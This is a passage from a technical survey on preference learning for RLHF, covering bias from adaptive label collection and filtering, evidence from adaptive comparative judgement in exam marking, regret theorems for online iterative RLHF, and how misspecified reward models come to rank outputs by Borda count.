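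Ordinary confidence intervals can also fail, because they are calculated as if the number of comparisons were fixed in advance. Suppose engineers keep sending labelers two equally good outputs until a 95% interval for the win rate excludes one half. If they check the interval at five evenly spaced points, they have about a 14% chance of finding a preference that does not exist, rather than 5%. That chance approaches 100% as they keep checking indefinitely.

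A fixed budget of labels does not guarantee valid intervals either. In 1982, Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei showed that the usual intervals for linear regression remain valid in large adaptive samples if the information gathered approaches an amount that one could have predicted in advance. RLHF with a small KL weight may violate this condition. If two outputs are equally good, noise in the labels determines which one gets the higher reward estimate. Even if the difference is slight, the policy then produces that output far more often than the other, and a repeat of the project might favor the other output. Confidence sets built from martingale inequalities avoid this problem, but they are wider.

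Extra labels can also remove the bias. Nie and colleagues tested a correction that models the selection process and a simpler method that uses held-out data for the estimate. In the example above, engineers could collect two labels for each comparison, using one to decide whether to continue and the other to estimate the win rate. The estimate would then average 0.5, but it would require twice as many labels.

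### Choosing pairs before labelling and filtering them afterwards

The argument for fair labels allows almost any rule for choosing pairs, as long as the rule does not use the pair's own label. Many projects also discard comparisons after people have labelled them. Let $k_i = 1$ if engineers keep comparison $i$ and $k_i = 0$ if they drop it. The average gradient that the comparison contributes is

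$$\mathbb{E}\big[k_i g_i \mid H_{i-1}, x_i, y_{i,1}, y_{i,2}\big] = \mathrm{Cov}(k_i, c_i)\,\nabla_\phi\Delta_i(\phi^*),$$

where the covariance is also taken given the past and the pair. If engineers decide before seeing the label, the covariance is zero. They may safely skip a pair because the reward model predicts a close call. Dropping it because the labeler found it close is a different matter.

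Suppose three labelers judge each pair independently, and engineers keep only unanimous verdicts. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time, all three labelers choose A in 21.6% of cases and B in 6.4%, so A is preferred in 77% of the verdicts that remain. Filtering has raised the odds from $1.5$ to $1.5^3$, which makes the fitted reward difference three times too large. The same happens for every pair, and more data will not correct it. The ranking of outputs stays the same, but the policy behaves as if the engineers had divided $\beta$ by three.

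Dropping ties can do more damage. Suppose that labelers perceive the reward difference with random (logistic) noise and declare a tie when the perceived difference is less than 1 in either direction. Let A be one unit better than B, and B one unit better than C. After engineers drop the ties, the remaining labels imply a difference of 1.43 for A against B and for B against C, but 2.74 for A against C instead of the 2.87 that consistent rewards would require. No assignment of rewards fits all three, so dropping ties has made a realizable reward model misspecified, and the choice of pairs now affects the learned rewards even with unlimited labels. Dropping ties loses data without distorting the rewards if the chance of a tie depends only on the pair and the odds between the two decisive answers still follow the Bradley-Terry model.

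The worst filter would discard labels that contradict the current reward model, on the assumption that they are mistakes. If the model wrongly scores A above B, this filter would keep only the labels for that pair that favour A, even if people prefer B 70% of the time.

### What happened when examiners paired essays adaptively

Exam researchers have tested adaptive pairing with human judges. In comparative judgement, examiners compare pairs of students' work, and software converts their choices into Bradley-Terry scores. The adaptive version uses the scores so far to choose the next pairs.

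*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes an early trial with 357 design portfolios and 28 judges. The software paired portfolios at random in the first round and matched those with equal numbers of wins in the next three. After that, it chose pairs in which it estimated the better portfolio's odds of winning at about two to one. The judges made 3,416 comparisons, fewer than 6% of the possible pairs, and the software calculated a reliability of 0.95. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reports a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays and 23 judges.

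These figures are values of the *scale separation reliability*, for which Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, give a formula equivalent to

$$\text{SSR} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared standard error of the scores}}{\text{variance of the fitted scores}}.$$

The reliability coefficient is meant to estimate the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality. But simulations in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) produced values above 0.8 from random data, for which the true share is zero.

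Adaptive pairing can produce this result by making chance errors point in the same direction. Suppose early luck ranks four equally good essays A, B, C, D, and each then beats the next in six of ten comparisons. The fitted differences add up along the chain, so the model predicts that A would beat D 77% of the time. If the software pairs only neighbours, no judge compares A with D. If someone had fixed the chain in advance, the errors would have pointed in random directions and partly cancelled. The individual judgements are as fair as before, but the fitted scores spread out too far and the usual standard errors are too small.

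Bramley and Vitello checked for the same effect with real judges, using 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam that students in England take at 16. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, by Benton and Gallacher, describes the design. Eighteen examiners judged adaptive pairs, averaging 14.4 judgements per essay, and sixteen others judged random pairs, averaging 13.4. The reported reliability was 0.97 for adaptive pairing and 0.72 for random pairing. When judges compared every essay in a subset with every other, the adaptive figure fell to 0.82, according to *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017). The published version gives 0.84, which means the apparent share of error rose from 3% to about 16%.

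The scores from random pairing also correlated slightly more closely with the principal examiner's marks and, in Benton and Gallacher's analysis, with the same students' coursework and English literature results. The higher reported reliability brought no visible gain in accuracy.

Adaptive pairing does not always inflate reliability. Kimbell cites two mathematics studies in which it gave a reliability of about 0.9, and separate panels of judges produced rankings that correlated at 0.86 and 0.87. But in a trial with International Baccalaureate essays, the reported reliability was 0.95 while the two panels' rankings correlated at only 0.64. Real disagreement between the panels may explain part of that gap, since Crompvoets and colleagues note that the formula also overestimates reliability when judges apply different standards.

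The software's developers responded in 2018 by recommending a minimum gap between the estimated scores of paired items. At a gap of 1.5 units, the better item should win about 82% of the time. They also advised at least 15 rounds of judging before trusting the reliability figure. Crompvoets and colleagues suggest 41 comparisons per item for comparative judgement in general, though they caution that the number depends on the set of items. Recent practice often falls well short of that. *Beyond reliability* (Egelandsdal and Færstad, 2026) ranked 107 law exams using about 15 comparisons per exam and reported reliabilities of 0.85 to 0.89, but fewer than half of the resulting grades exactly matched the original ones.

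Bramley accepted the 2018 changes but asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble, since random pairing gives a trustworthy figure and only takes longer. The argument is strong when the essays already exist and random pairing will reach all of them. In RLHF, random pairs from the reference policy might never include the outputs that matter after training, so giving up adaptive collection is a greater loss. Engineers can still use the examiners' check by pairing some of the current policy's outputs at random, collecting fresh labels and keeping them out of training.

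## What do the theorems on online iterative RLHF assume and prove?

Theorems on online iterative RLHF bound how far the policy falls short of the best one after a given number of comparisons. Valid confidence sets don't guarantee that this gap is small, because they may stay wide in the directions that matter, so a policy can learn from perfectly fair labels and still perform badly. The theorems show that learning can succeed when the policy picks the pairs, and in one case that the policy's influence on its own data speeds up learning. The number of comparisons required depends heavily on the KL weight $\beta$ and on which policy supplies the second output in each pair.

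### The shared assumptions

All these theorems cover the mildest form of dependence, in which the learner's policy affects only which pairs of responses people compare. The prompt distribution stays fixed, as does the probability of each label given a prompt and pair, which usually follows the Bradley-Terry model. The theorems also assume that the class of reward models contains the true reward function (realizability) and that rewards lie within a known range, often 0 to 1.

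The goal is to maximize the KL-penalized objective with a fixed reference policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, point out that if engineers instead penalize departures from the previous round's policy, each round pushes the policy further towards high reward. After $K$ rounds, the effect is the same as dividing $\beta$ by $K$, and the policy eventually produces only the highest-scoring output.

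Theorists usually also assume that training finds the exact optimum for each reward model, which real training does not reach.

Let $\pi^*$ be the exact solution for the true reward, and let $V(\pi)$ be the KL-penalized objective of a policy under the true reward. The formula for the objective given earlier implies that a policy's shortfall is

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

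The *regret* after $T$ rounds is the sum of the shortfalls of all the policies used. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds is about 0.01 if regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ and about 0.0009 if it grows like $\log T$. Reaching a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ labeled comparisons at the first rate and about $1/\varepsilon$ at the second.

### A second policy that explores

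Xiong and colleagues use a different policy to generate each output in a pair. The first output comes from the main policy, which is the exact solution for the current reward model. The second comes from what they call an enhancer, a policy chosen only to make the comparison informative. The guarantee covers only the main policy, so the enhancer's outputs can be poor.

To see why this works, take the setting from the previous section, where rewards are linear in $d$ features and $\Sigma$ records how thoroughly past comparisons have tested each direction. Let $\bar z_t$ be the difference between the average features of outputs from $\pi^*$ and from the main policy $\pi_t$. Then

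$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_t) = (\phi^* - \hat\phi_t)^\top \bar z_t - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t).$$

The first term is the reward model's error in comparing the best policy with the main one. With high probability, it is at most the width of the confidence set times the uncertainty about that comparison, $\sqrt{\bar z_t^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar z_t}$.

The learner doesn't know $\pi^*$, so it can't sample from it to reduce this uncertainty. But the left-hand side can't be negative, so the KL term for $\pi^*$ can't exceed the uncertainty, which limits which policies could be $\pi^*$. The enhancer is the policy within this limit that has the greatest uncertainty relative to the main policy, so its uncertainty is at least as large as that of $\pi^*$. Labels on pairs from the main policy and the enhancer reduce the enhancer's uncertainty, and the elliptical potential lemma shows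 that it can't stay large for many rounds. Once it is small, the uncertainty for $\pi^*$ is small too, so the main policy must be close to the best.

The theorem gives a batch size of $d/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ and about $d\log d$ rounds, where $\gamma$ is again the slope of the logistic function at the largest reward difference. In total, a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of

$$\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}$$

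comparisons, ignoring logarithms. The $d$ here counts the features of the reward, not the size of the language model. The number of comparisons also does not depend on $\beta$ or on how well the reference policy covers good outputs.

With $d=100$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $B=1$, the formulas give about 650 rounds of 260,000 comparisons each, or about 170 million in total. Anthropic's online project collected 22,000 comparisons. The bound shows that a polynomial number of labels is enough in the worst case, but it isn't useful for setting a labelling budget. It also guarantees only that at least one round produces a good main policy, and engineers would need a validation set to identify such a round.

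The enhancer has no simple formula for a neural network. Xiong and colleagues suggest that some common practices serve as rough substitutes, although the theorem's guarantee does not cover them. These practices include the ways Anthropic and Meta varied their paired responses, as well as sampling several responses and sending the highest-scoring one as the second output.

They also analyse a simpler option in which the reference policy always supplies the second output. Their bound for this option depends on how well the existing and new comparisons together cover the difference between $\pi^*$ and the reference policy. The bound guarantees little without a good initial dataset.

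### Sampling from the current best estimate

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the simpler option works even without an initial dataset. In each round, the algorithm fits a reward model to all comparisons so far and computes the policy that is the exact solution for that model. This policy generates one output, the reference policy generates the other, and a labeler compares them.

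They call this *greedy sampling* because the policy relies on the current estimate without any allowance for uncertainty. In an ordinary bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly picks from a set of options, a greedy learner can get stuck on an inferior one, as Nie and colleagues found. The KL penalty rules this out by forcing the policy to stay random. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every candidate policy satisfies

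$$e^{-1/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;\le\; e^{1/\beta}.$$

This follows from the exact solution, where the ratio equals $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. The numerator lies between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$, and so does $Z(x)$, because it is an average of such numerators. At $\beta=1$, an output that the reference policy produces 1% of the time keeps a probability of at least 0.37%, however badly the reward model underrates it. Labels can therefore still correct its score.

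The penalty also makes small errors cheap. Wu and colleagues use the inequality

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r_t - r^*)^2\big],$$

where the average is over the outputs of a policy somewhere between $\pi_t$ and $\pi^*$. Suppose that the reference policy produces two outputs equally often, their true rewards differ by 1, and $\beta=1$. If the reward model puts the difference at 1.2, the shortfall is 0.0037. At 1.1, it is 0.00095, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. Squared errors typically shrink like $1/t$ after $t$ comparisons, and the sum of $1/t$ over $T$ rounds grows like $\log T$. Without the penalty, the best policy always picks the top output, a wrong choice costs the full difference in reward, and the usual guarantee is $\sqrt{T}$.

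The resulting theorem bounds the regret by a constant times

$$e^{1/\beta}\; d_E\; \log(NT/\delta)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $N$ is the number of candidate reward models. The *eluder dimension* $d_E$ limits how often a new pair can reveal a disagreement between reward models that agreed on the earlier pairs. For linear rewards, it is roughly the number of features.

This regret counts only the greedy policy's outputs. When the second output comes from the reference policy, its quality never improves. If a project showed both outputs to real users, the bound would not include the loss in quality from the second.

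Wu and colleagues proved a similar result for preferences that no reward function can represent, such as a cycle among three outputs. The learner estimates the probability that each output beats each other one, then seeks a policy that no rival can beat on average after KL penalties are applied to both policies. The theorem still requires the learner's class of candidates to contain the true probabilities.

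### The price of a small KL weight

The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ arises from relying on the policy's own randomness for exploration. The labels test the reward model on outputs from the current and reference policies, but the shortfall depends on the reward model's accuracy on a different policy's outputs. An output may be far more common under that policy than in the data, so the proof multiplies the error by the largest possible ratio between the two frequencies.

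At $\beta=0.1$, the factor in the theorem's statement is about 22,000, but the full proof applies the ratio twice and ends with $e^{2/\beta}$, or about 485 million. With the proof's other constants, the bound is about 53 billion before multiplying by the eluder dimension and the logarithm. No policy of this kind can lose more than 2 units of value in a round, so even if those two factors were only 1, the bound would be uninformative for the first 26 billion comparisons. At the values of $\beta$ that Meta reported, the bound would only become informative after more comparisons than anyone could conceivably label.

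The algorithm may do much better than its bound. In simulations with six possible outputs, greedy sampling lost only slightly more in total than methods that explore deliberately. Those comparisons used $\beta=1$, and further runs used values no lower than $\beta=1/3$, where $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 20. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about performance under weak penalties.

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. The two-output example from Xie and colleagues suggests that some exponential factor is unavoidable for methods that do not explore, although their proof is for online DPO rather than this algorithm.

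A small $\beta$ also reduces the benefit of cheap errors. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved that for small $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ below $1/4$, any algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\min\left(\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon},\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

samples on some problems, times a term for the size of the reward class. The two expressions are equal at $\varepsilon=\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ and a target shortfall of 0.001, the first is 10,000 and the second a million. With $\beta=0.005$, the KL penalty can speed learning up only once the shortfall is already below 0.005.

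The same paper gives a two-stage sampling method in which poor coverage by the reference policy adds to the number of samples instead of multiplying it. The method needs on the order of $\max(D^2/\beta^2,\, 1/(\beta\varepsilon))$ samples, where $D^2$ measures how much larger a reward error can be on a single output than on average over the reference policy's outputs. If $D^2=100$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, both terms equal 10,000, whereas multiplying the second term by $D^2$ would give a million.

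Deliberate exploration can remove the exponential factor. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) analysed an *optimistic* algorithm, which raises the estimated reward of an output according to how uncertain it is. The regret is of order $(1/\beta)\,d_E\log(NT)$, so at $\beta=0.1$ the factor is 10 rather than 22,000. But the theorem assumes that the learner observes a noisy numerical reward for each output, so it does not cover comparisons, though Zhao, Ye and colleagues expect known techniques to extend it to them.

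*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) removed the eluder dimension from the bound for greedy sampling. That dimension can be very large for rich classes of reward models, so the earlier guarantee might be useless for them even at a large $\beta$. The proof uses the fact that the probabilities any two candidate policies give the same output differ by at most a bounded factor. Data from past policies therefore cover the current policy's outputs up to a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$, and the expected squared error after $t$ rounds is of order $e^{2/\beta}/t$. So under a strong KL penalty, letting the policy choose the data increases the error by at most a constant factor. The results cover both numerical rewards and comparisons.

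Wang and colleagues conclude that greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong, and optimism when it is weak. If we ignore constants and assume numerical rewards, an eluder dimension of 1,000 and 10,000 rounds, the greedy bound is smaller when the penalty coefficient $\beta$ exceeds about 0.43. Language model projects typically use far smaller values.

The regret bound also depends on where the second output comes from. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) also analyses greedy sampling, but takes the second output from a policy chosen to cover all the relevant features. The regret is then of order $(1/\beta)(\log T)^2$, with no exponential in $1/\beta$. However, the bound has a factor of $d^4$, which is 100 million for 100 features, and the method requires such a covering policy.

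### How on-policy training improves its own data

Kim and colleagues study a method with no exploring policy and no fixed source for the second output. They begin with DPO, which fits the policy to comparisons directly. Rearranging the exact solution shows that the reward of an output equals $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a constant for each prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model and minimizes

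$$-\sum_i \log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right).$$

Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons. In *on-policy DPO*, the current policy generates both outputs of every new pair. The version in the theorem collects $n$ pairs per round and fits the next policy to those pairs alone.

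The candidate policies have the form $\pi_\theta \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\theta^\top f(x,y))$, where $f(x,y)$ is a vector of $d$ features and $\theta$ has length at most $R$. The reference policy corresponds to $\theta=0$ and the target policy $\pi^*$ to some $\theta^*$, so training starts at most a distance $R$ from the target. The vector $\theta^*$ is the true reward's parameters divided by $\beta$, so for a given reward function, a smaller $\beta$ puts the target further from the reference policy.

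Coverage measures how much less informative a policy's pairs are than the target policy's pairs. Let $C(r)$ be the largest factor by which the variance of the features in any direction can be greater under the target policy than under a policy within distance $r$ of the target. If $C(r)=1{,}000$, the target's outputs may have a thousand times the variance of the current policy's outputs in some direction. The current policy's outputs would then be nearly identical in that direction, so comparing them would give little information about it. The factor $C(r)$ is 1 when $r=0$ and never exceeds $e^{2r}$.

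Suppose the policy in round $k$ is within distance $r_k$ of the target. With high probability, the next policy is within $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{A}{n}\,C(r_k), \qquad A = \frac{52\,e^{4\beta R}\,d}{\lambda\beta^2}\,\log\frac{9\beta R n}{\delta},$$

as long as $r_{k+1}$ is no larger than $R$ or $1/(2\beta)$. Here $\lambda$ is the smallest variance of the target policy's features in any direction. A smaller error improves coverage, which makes the next error smaller again.

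If $\beta=1/3$, $R=3$ and coverage has its worst-case form $C(r)=e^{2r}$, the coverage factor starts at 403. With batches of $200A$ comparisons, the error bound falls from 3 to 1.42, 0.29, 0.095 and 0.078, then levels off near 0.076. By then the coverage factor is below 1.2, and only a larger batch would reduce the bound much further. With batches of $100A$, the first step only lowers the bound to 2.0, which is above the limit of $1/(2\beta)=1.5$, so the recursion cannot start.

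The main theorem generalizes this threshold. If the batch size exceeds a multiple of $A\,C(R)$, the error falls by at least a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor of order $\sqrt{A/n}$. The worst coverage determines how large the batches must be, but it no longer affects the final error.

A learner with fixed data gets no such improvement. Kim and colleagues show that any method using only $n$ pairs from the reference policy has, on some problems, an expected error of at least order $\sqrt{d\,C(R)/n}$. The square of this bound is proportional to the coverage factor $C(R)$, however large $n$ is.

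Dropping constants and most logarithms, the number of comparisons for an error of $\varepsilon$ is

$$\frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ with fixed data,}\qquad \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C(R)\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)\ \text{ with on-policy DPO.}$$

For a coverage factor of 1,000, a radius of 4 and a target error of 0.1, this gives 100,000 comparisons with fixed data and about 3,700 with on-policy DPO. For a target error of 0.01, it gives 10 million with fixed data and 160,000 with on-policy DPO.

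Dropping the constants makes on-policy DPO look better than it is. In the example with $R=3$, the constant $A$ is at least 2.5 million with only ten features, and the batch size must be a large multiple of $A$. The formulas are better evidence of how the two methods scale than of how many labels either needs.

In this theorem, the gain comes from the feedback loop. As the policy moves towards the target, its pairs become more informative about the target, and training on their labels moves it closer still. The same loop can preserve errors when a policy almost never shows people a good output. The outcome here depends on whether the first batch carries enough information to move the policy in the right direction.

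Below the threshold, the theorem guarantees neither progress nor failure, so on-policy DPO might improve more slowly, or it might stall as in the example from Xie and colleagues. The threshold can be very high. With rewards of size 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the radius is about 10 and the worst-case coverage factor is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, the same number as in the proof for greedy sampling. Kim and colleagues note that the actual factor may be far smaller. They also propose mixing in outputs from a fixed design, which removes the dependence on coverage.

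The recursion also suggests how to divide a labelling budget among rounds. To shrink an error of size $r$ by a given factor, the batch size must be proportional to $C(r)/r^2$. With $C(r)=e^{2r}$, this quantity is 45 at $r=3$, about 7 at $r=1$ and 122 at $r=0.1$. Large batches are therefore most useful early, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the remaining error is small.

The guarantee concerns agreement with whoever supplies the labels, so if an AI judge replaces people, the policy converges to the judge's preferences, including any mistakes.

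### Exploration bonuses and the range of rewards

XPO, the method that Xie and colleagues proposed as an alternative to online DPO, adds an incentive to explore, and so does VPO. Both choose the next reward estimate by a rule of the form

$$\hat r_{t+1} = \arg\max_r \Big\{\text{log-likelihood of the labels under } r \;+\; \alpha \max_\pi J(r,\pi)\Big\},$$

where $J(r,\pi)$ is the KL-penalized objective for reward $r$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. If two reward estimates fit the labels about equally well, the rule prefers the one that promises a better policy. It gives untested outputs the benefit of the doubt, the policy then produces them, and labels confirm or correct the optimistic scores. For XPO, the number of comparisons grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ without any requirement that the reference policy cover good outputs. The details of the bonus matter, as Li and Yan's counterexample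 to VPO shows.

These guarantees contain a different exponential factor, which grows with the range of the rewards. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces it to comparisons that are too one-sided. Suppose one output is 5 units better than a rival and another is 6 units better. People prefer them to that rival 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, respectively, and it takes many labels to tell these rates apart. If labelers compare the two good outputs with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time, so far fewer labels are needed to identify it.

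They therefore argue that taking the second output from the reference policy is bound to work poorly as the main policy improves. The theorem for greedy sampling uses the same arrangement, but it doesn't necessarily contradict them, because Wu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, which means no output can win more than 73% of its comparisons. That assumption fails if people nearly always prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, as they might on questions with a single solution.

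The paper's own method, SE-POPO, keeps the two outputs in each comparison close in reward by updating the source of the second output. Training runs in intervals, and the policy learned in one interval supplies the second outputs in the next. The bonus favors a high predicted win rate against these outputs, rather than a high predicted reward. The proof relies on a bound that holds for any output whose reward exceeds the second output's by at most one unit. Such an output's reward falls short of the best output's by at most $20R_{\max}$ times the difference in their win rates against the second output, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards. The number of comparisons needed therefore grows polynomially with $R_{\max}$ instead of exponentially. The guarantee is for the true reward, without a KL penalty.

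### Which assumption supports which conclusion

| Assumption | Conclusion that depends on it | Without the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts and label law | Labels from every round measure the same reward on the same kind of prompt | Old comparisons may describe preferences that people no longer have |
| Realizability | The fitted rewards approach the true ones, whichever pairs the policy picks | The learned rewards can depend on the choice of pairs, even with unlimited labels |
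| Bounded rewards | Every label on a pair of different outputs carries a minimum amount of information | Most bounds grow exponentially with the reward range; the bound for SE-POPO grows polynomially |
| KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy | Every output keeps at least $e^{-1/\beta}$ of its reference probability, which gives greedy sampling logarithmic regret (Wu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues) | Greedy sampling can stop producing good outputs altogether |
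| A second policy that seeks out uncertainty | About $d^2/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons are enough, whatever the initial data (Xiong and colleagues) | The bound depends on how well existing comparisons cover good outputs |
| Batches above the coverage threshold | Coverage improves and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round, down to a floor (Kim and colleagues) | No guarantee of progress or of failure |
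| Exact optimization in each round | The bounds apply to the policy that engineers actually train | Any optimization error adds to the shortfall |

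## What does the reward model learn if it cannot represent people's preferences?

A reward model that cannot represent people's preferences still converges as labels accumulate, but the result depends on which pairs people labeled. Because the policy chooses those pairs, it helps determine the result even when labels are unlimited and people's preferences are fixed.

### The best fit for a given set of pairs

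Let $p(x, y_1, y_2)$ be the share of people who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. As shown earlier, only the KL term of the expected loss depends on the reward model. With unlimited comparisons from policy $\pi$, the fit therefore converges to

$$\phi(\pi) = \arg\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;(y_1,y_2)\sim q_\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x,y_1,y_2)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_1)-r_\phi(x,y_2))\big)\Big].$$

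*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves this for any source of comparisons. If the class of reward models can represent people's preferences exactly, the weights $q_\pi$ don't affect what the model learns about the pairs that labelers see. Otherwise, improving the fit on some pairs reduces accuracy on others, and training gives more weight to the pairs that come up most often.

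*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies this to a reward model that engineers fit once, to pairs of outputs from the starting policy. As training changes the policy, the reward model that best fits its outputs changes too, and no amount of extra data from the starting policy corrects this mismatch. The paper proposes reweighting the old comparisons instead of collecting new ones. But a better fit on current outputs need not produce a better policy, because even the best fit gives up accuracy on some comparisons for accuracy on others.

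A reward model can be misspecified even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose half of the labelers consider A three units better than B and B three units better than C, while the other half are indifferent among all three. Each person follows the Bradley-Terry model. Together they prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C equally often. A single Bradley-Terry model would then predict that they prefer A to C 88% of the time, but the true figure is 75%. The fitted gap between A and C therefore depends on which pairs people label. It is 1.09 if they compare only A with C, and 1.95 if they compare only A with B and B with C.

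A perfect fit doesn't show that the scores reflect anyone's preferences, either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model always fits if one generator writes the winning outputs and another independently writes the losing ones. An output's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' probabilities of writing it, so the score measures which generator is more likely to have written the output.

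### A ranking that flips when one output disappears

Suppose 60% of labelers rank A over B over C, 40% rank B over C over A, and everyone always answers according to their own ranking. If all three pairs come up equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives B a score of 1.55, A 1.24 and C 0, so B comes first.

Now suppose the policy stops producing C. The only informative pair left is A against B, which A wins by 60 to 40. People's preferences have not changed, but the new fit puts A ahead by 0.41.

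The ranking can change without C disappearing completely. If the policy draws both outputs independently, the reward model ranks B first when C makes up more than 20% of the samples and A first when it makes up less. One round of training can push C below 20%. Starting from a reference policy that produces all three equally often, with $\beta=1$, the first fit leads to a policy that produces A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%. Refitting the reward model to pairs from that policy puts A first.

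| Comparison | People's actual choices | Fit to equal pairs | Fit to the first policy's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% | 55% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% | 85% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% | 82% |

The second fit is more accurate on A against B, which now comes up most often, and less accurate on A against C. If engineers instead pool equal numbers of comparisons from each round, the two outputs are nearly level, with B ahead by 0.02. Whether engineers keep the old data therefore affects which output wins.

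At $\beta=0.1$, the swings are much larger. The first policy produces B about 21 times as often as A and almost never produces C. The next policy produces A about 58 times as often as B.

Neither ranking is the true one. A majority prefers A to each of the other outputs, but 40% of people rank A last, whereas nobody ranks B last. No single reward describes this population, so the earlier proof that the true reward is always stable doesn't apply.

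### Average win rates and the Borda count

In the example, the order of the fitted scores matches the order of the average win rates. This holds generally when every output has its own free score and the two outputs in a pair are independent draws from the same distribution $\mu$. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each output's score is zero, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big],$$

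where $p(y\succ z)$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, with identical outputs counted as ties. The left side is the output's actual average win rate, and the right side is the rate that the model predicts. The right side rises with $r(y)$, so a higher win rate always means a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the identity back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating tournament players.

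This average win rate is a version of the *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many others voters rank below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on comparisons from people with different preferences ranks outputs by Borda count, assuming that all pairs are equally likely to be compared. In iterated RLHF, people compare outputs with those of the current policy, so the reward model ranks an output by how often it beats what the policy already produces.

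Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count replaces each person's utility for an output with its percentile among the candidates, then averages over people. This explains the flip. When C is common, the 40% who rank B over C over A have many candidates between B and A, so their preference for B counts heavily. When C is rare, their preference counts for much less, and the majority prevails.

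Percentiles also lose information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose the information raises utility by 10 units for the 20% of users who need it and lowers it by 1 unit for everyone else. Including it raises average utility by 1.2 units, but users prefer the response without it in 80% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by average utility from such comparisons, however many it has.

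Their experiments found a related effect in real data. They trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, half of which labelers had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and tested them on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness data scored the harmful response higher in 4% of cases, and the one trained on both kinds did so in 25%. The helpfulness data was still needed, because the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful response. The experiment did not vary how the pairs were sampled, so it supports the claim about mixed criteria but not the claim about the policy's influence.

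The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with equal pairs, the majority could get A ranked first by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average win rate from 70% to 40%.

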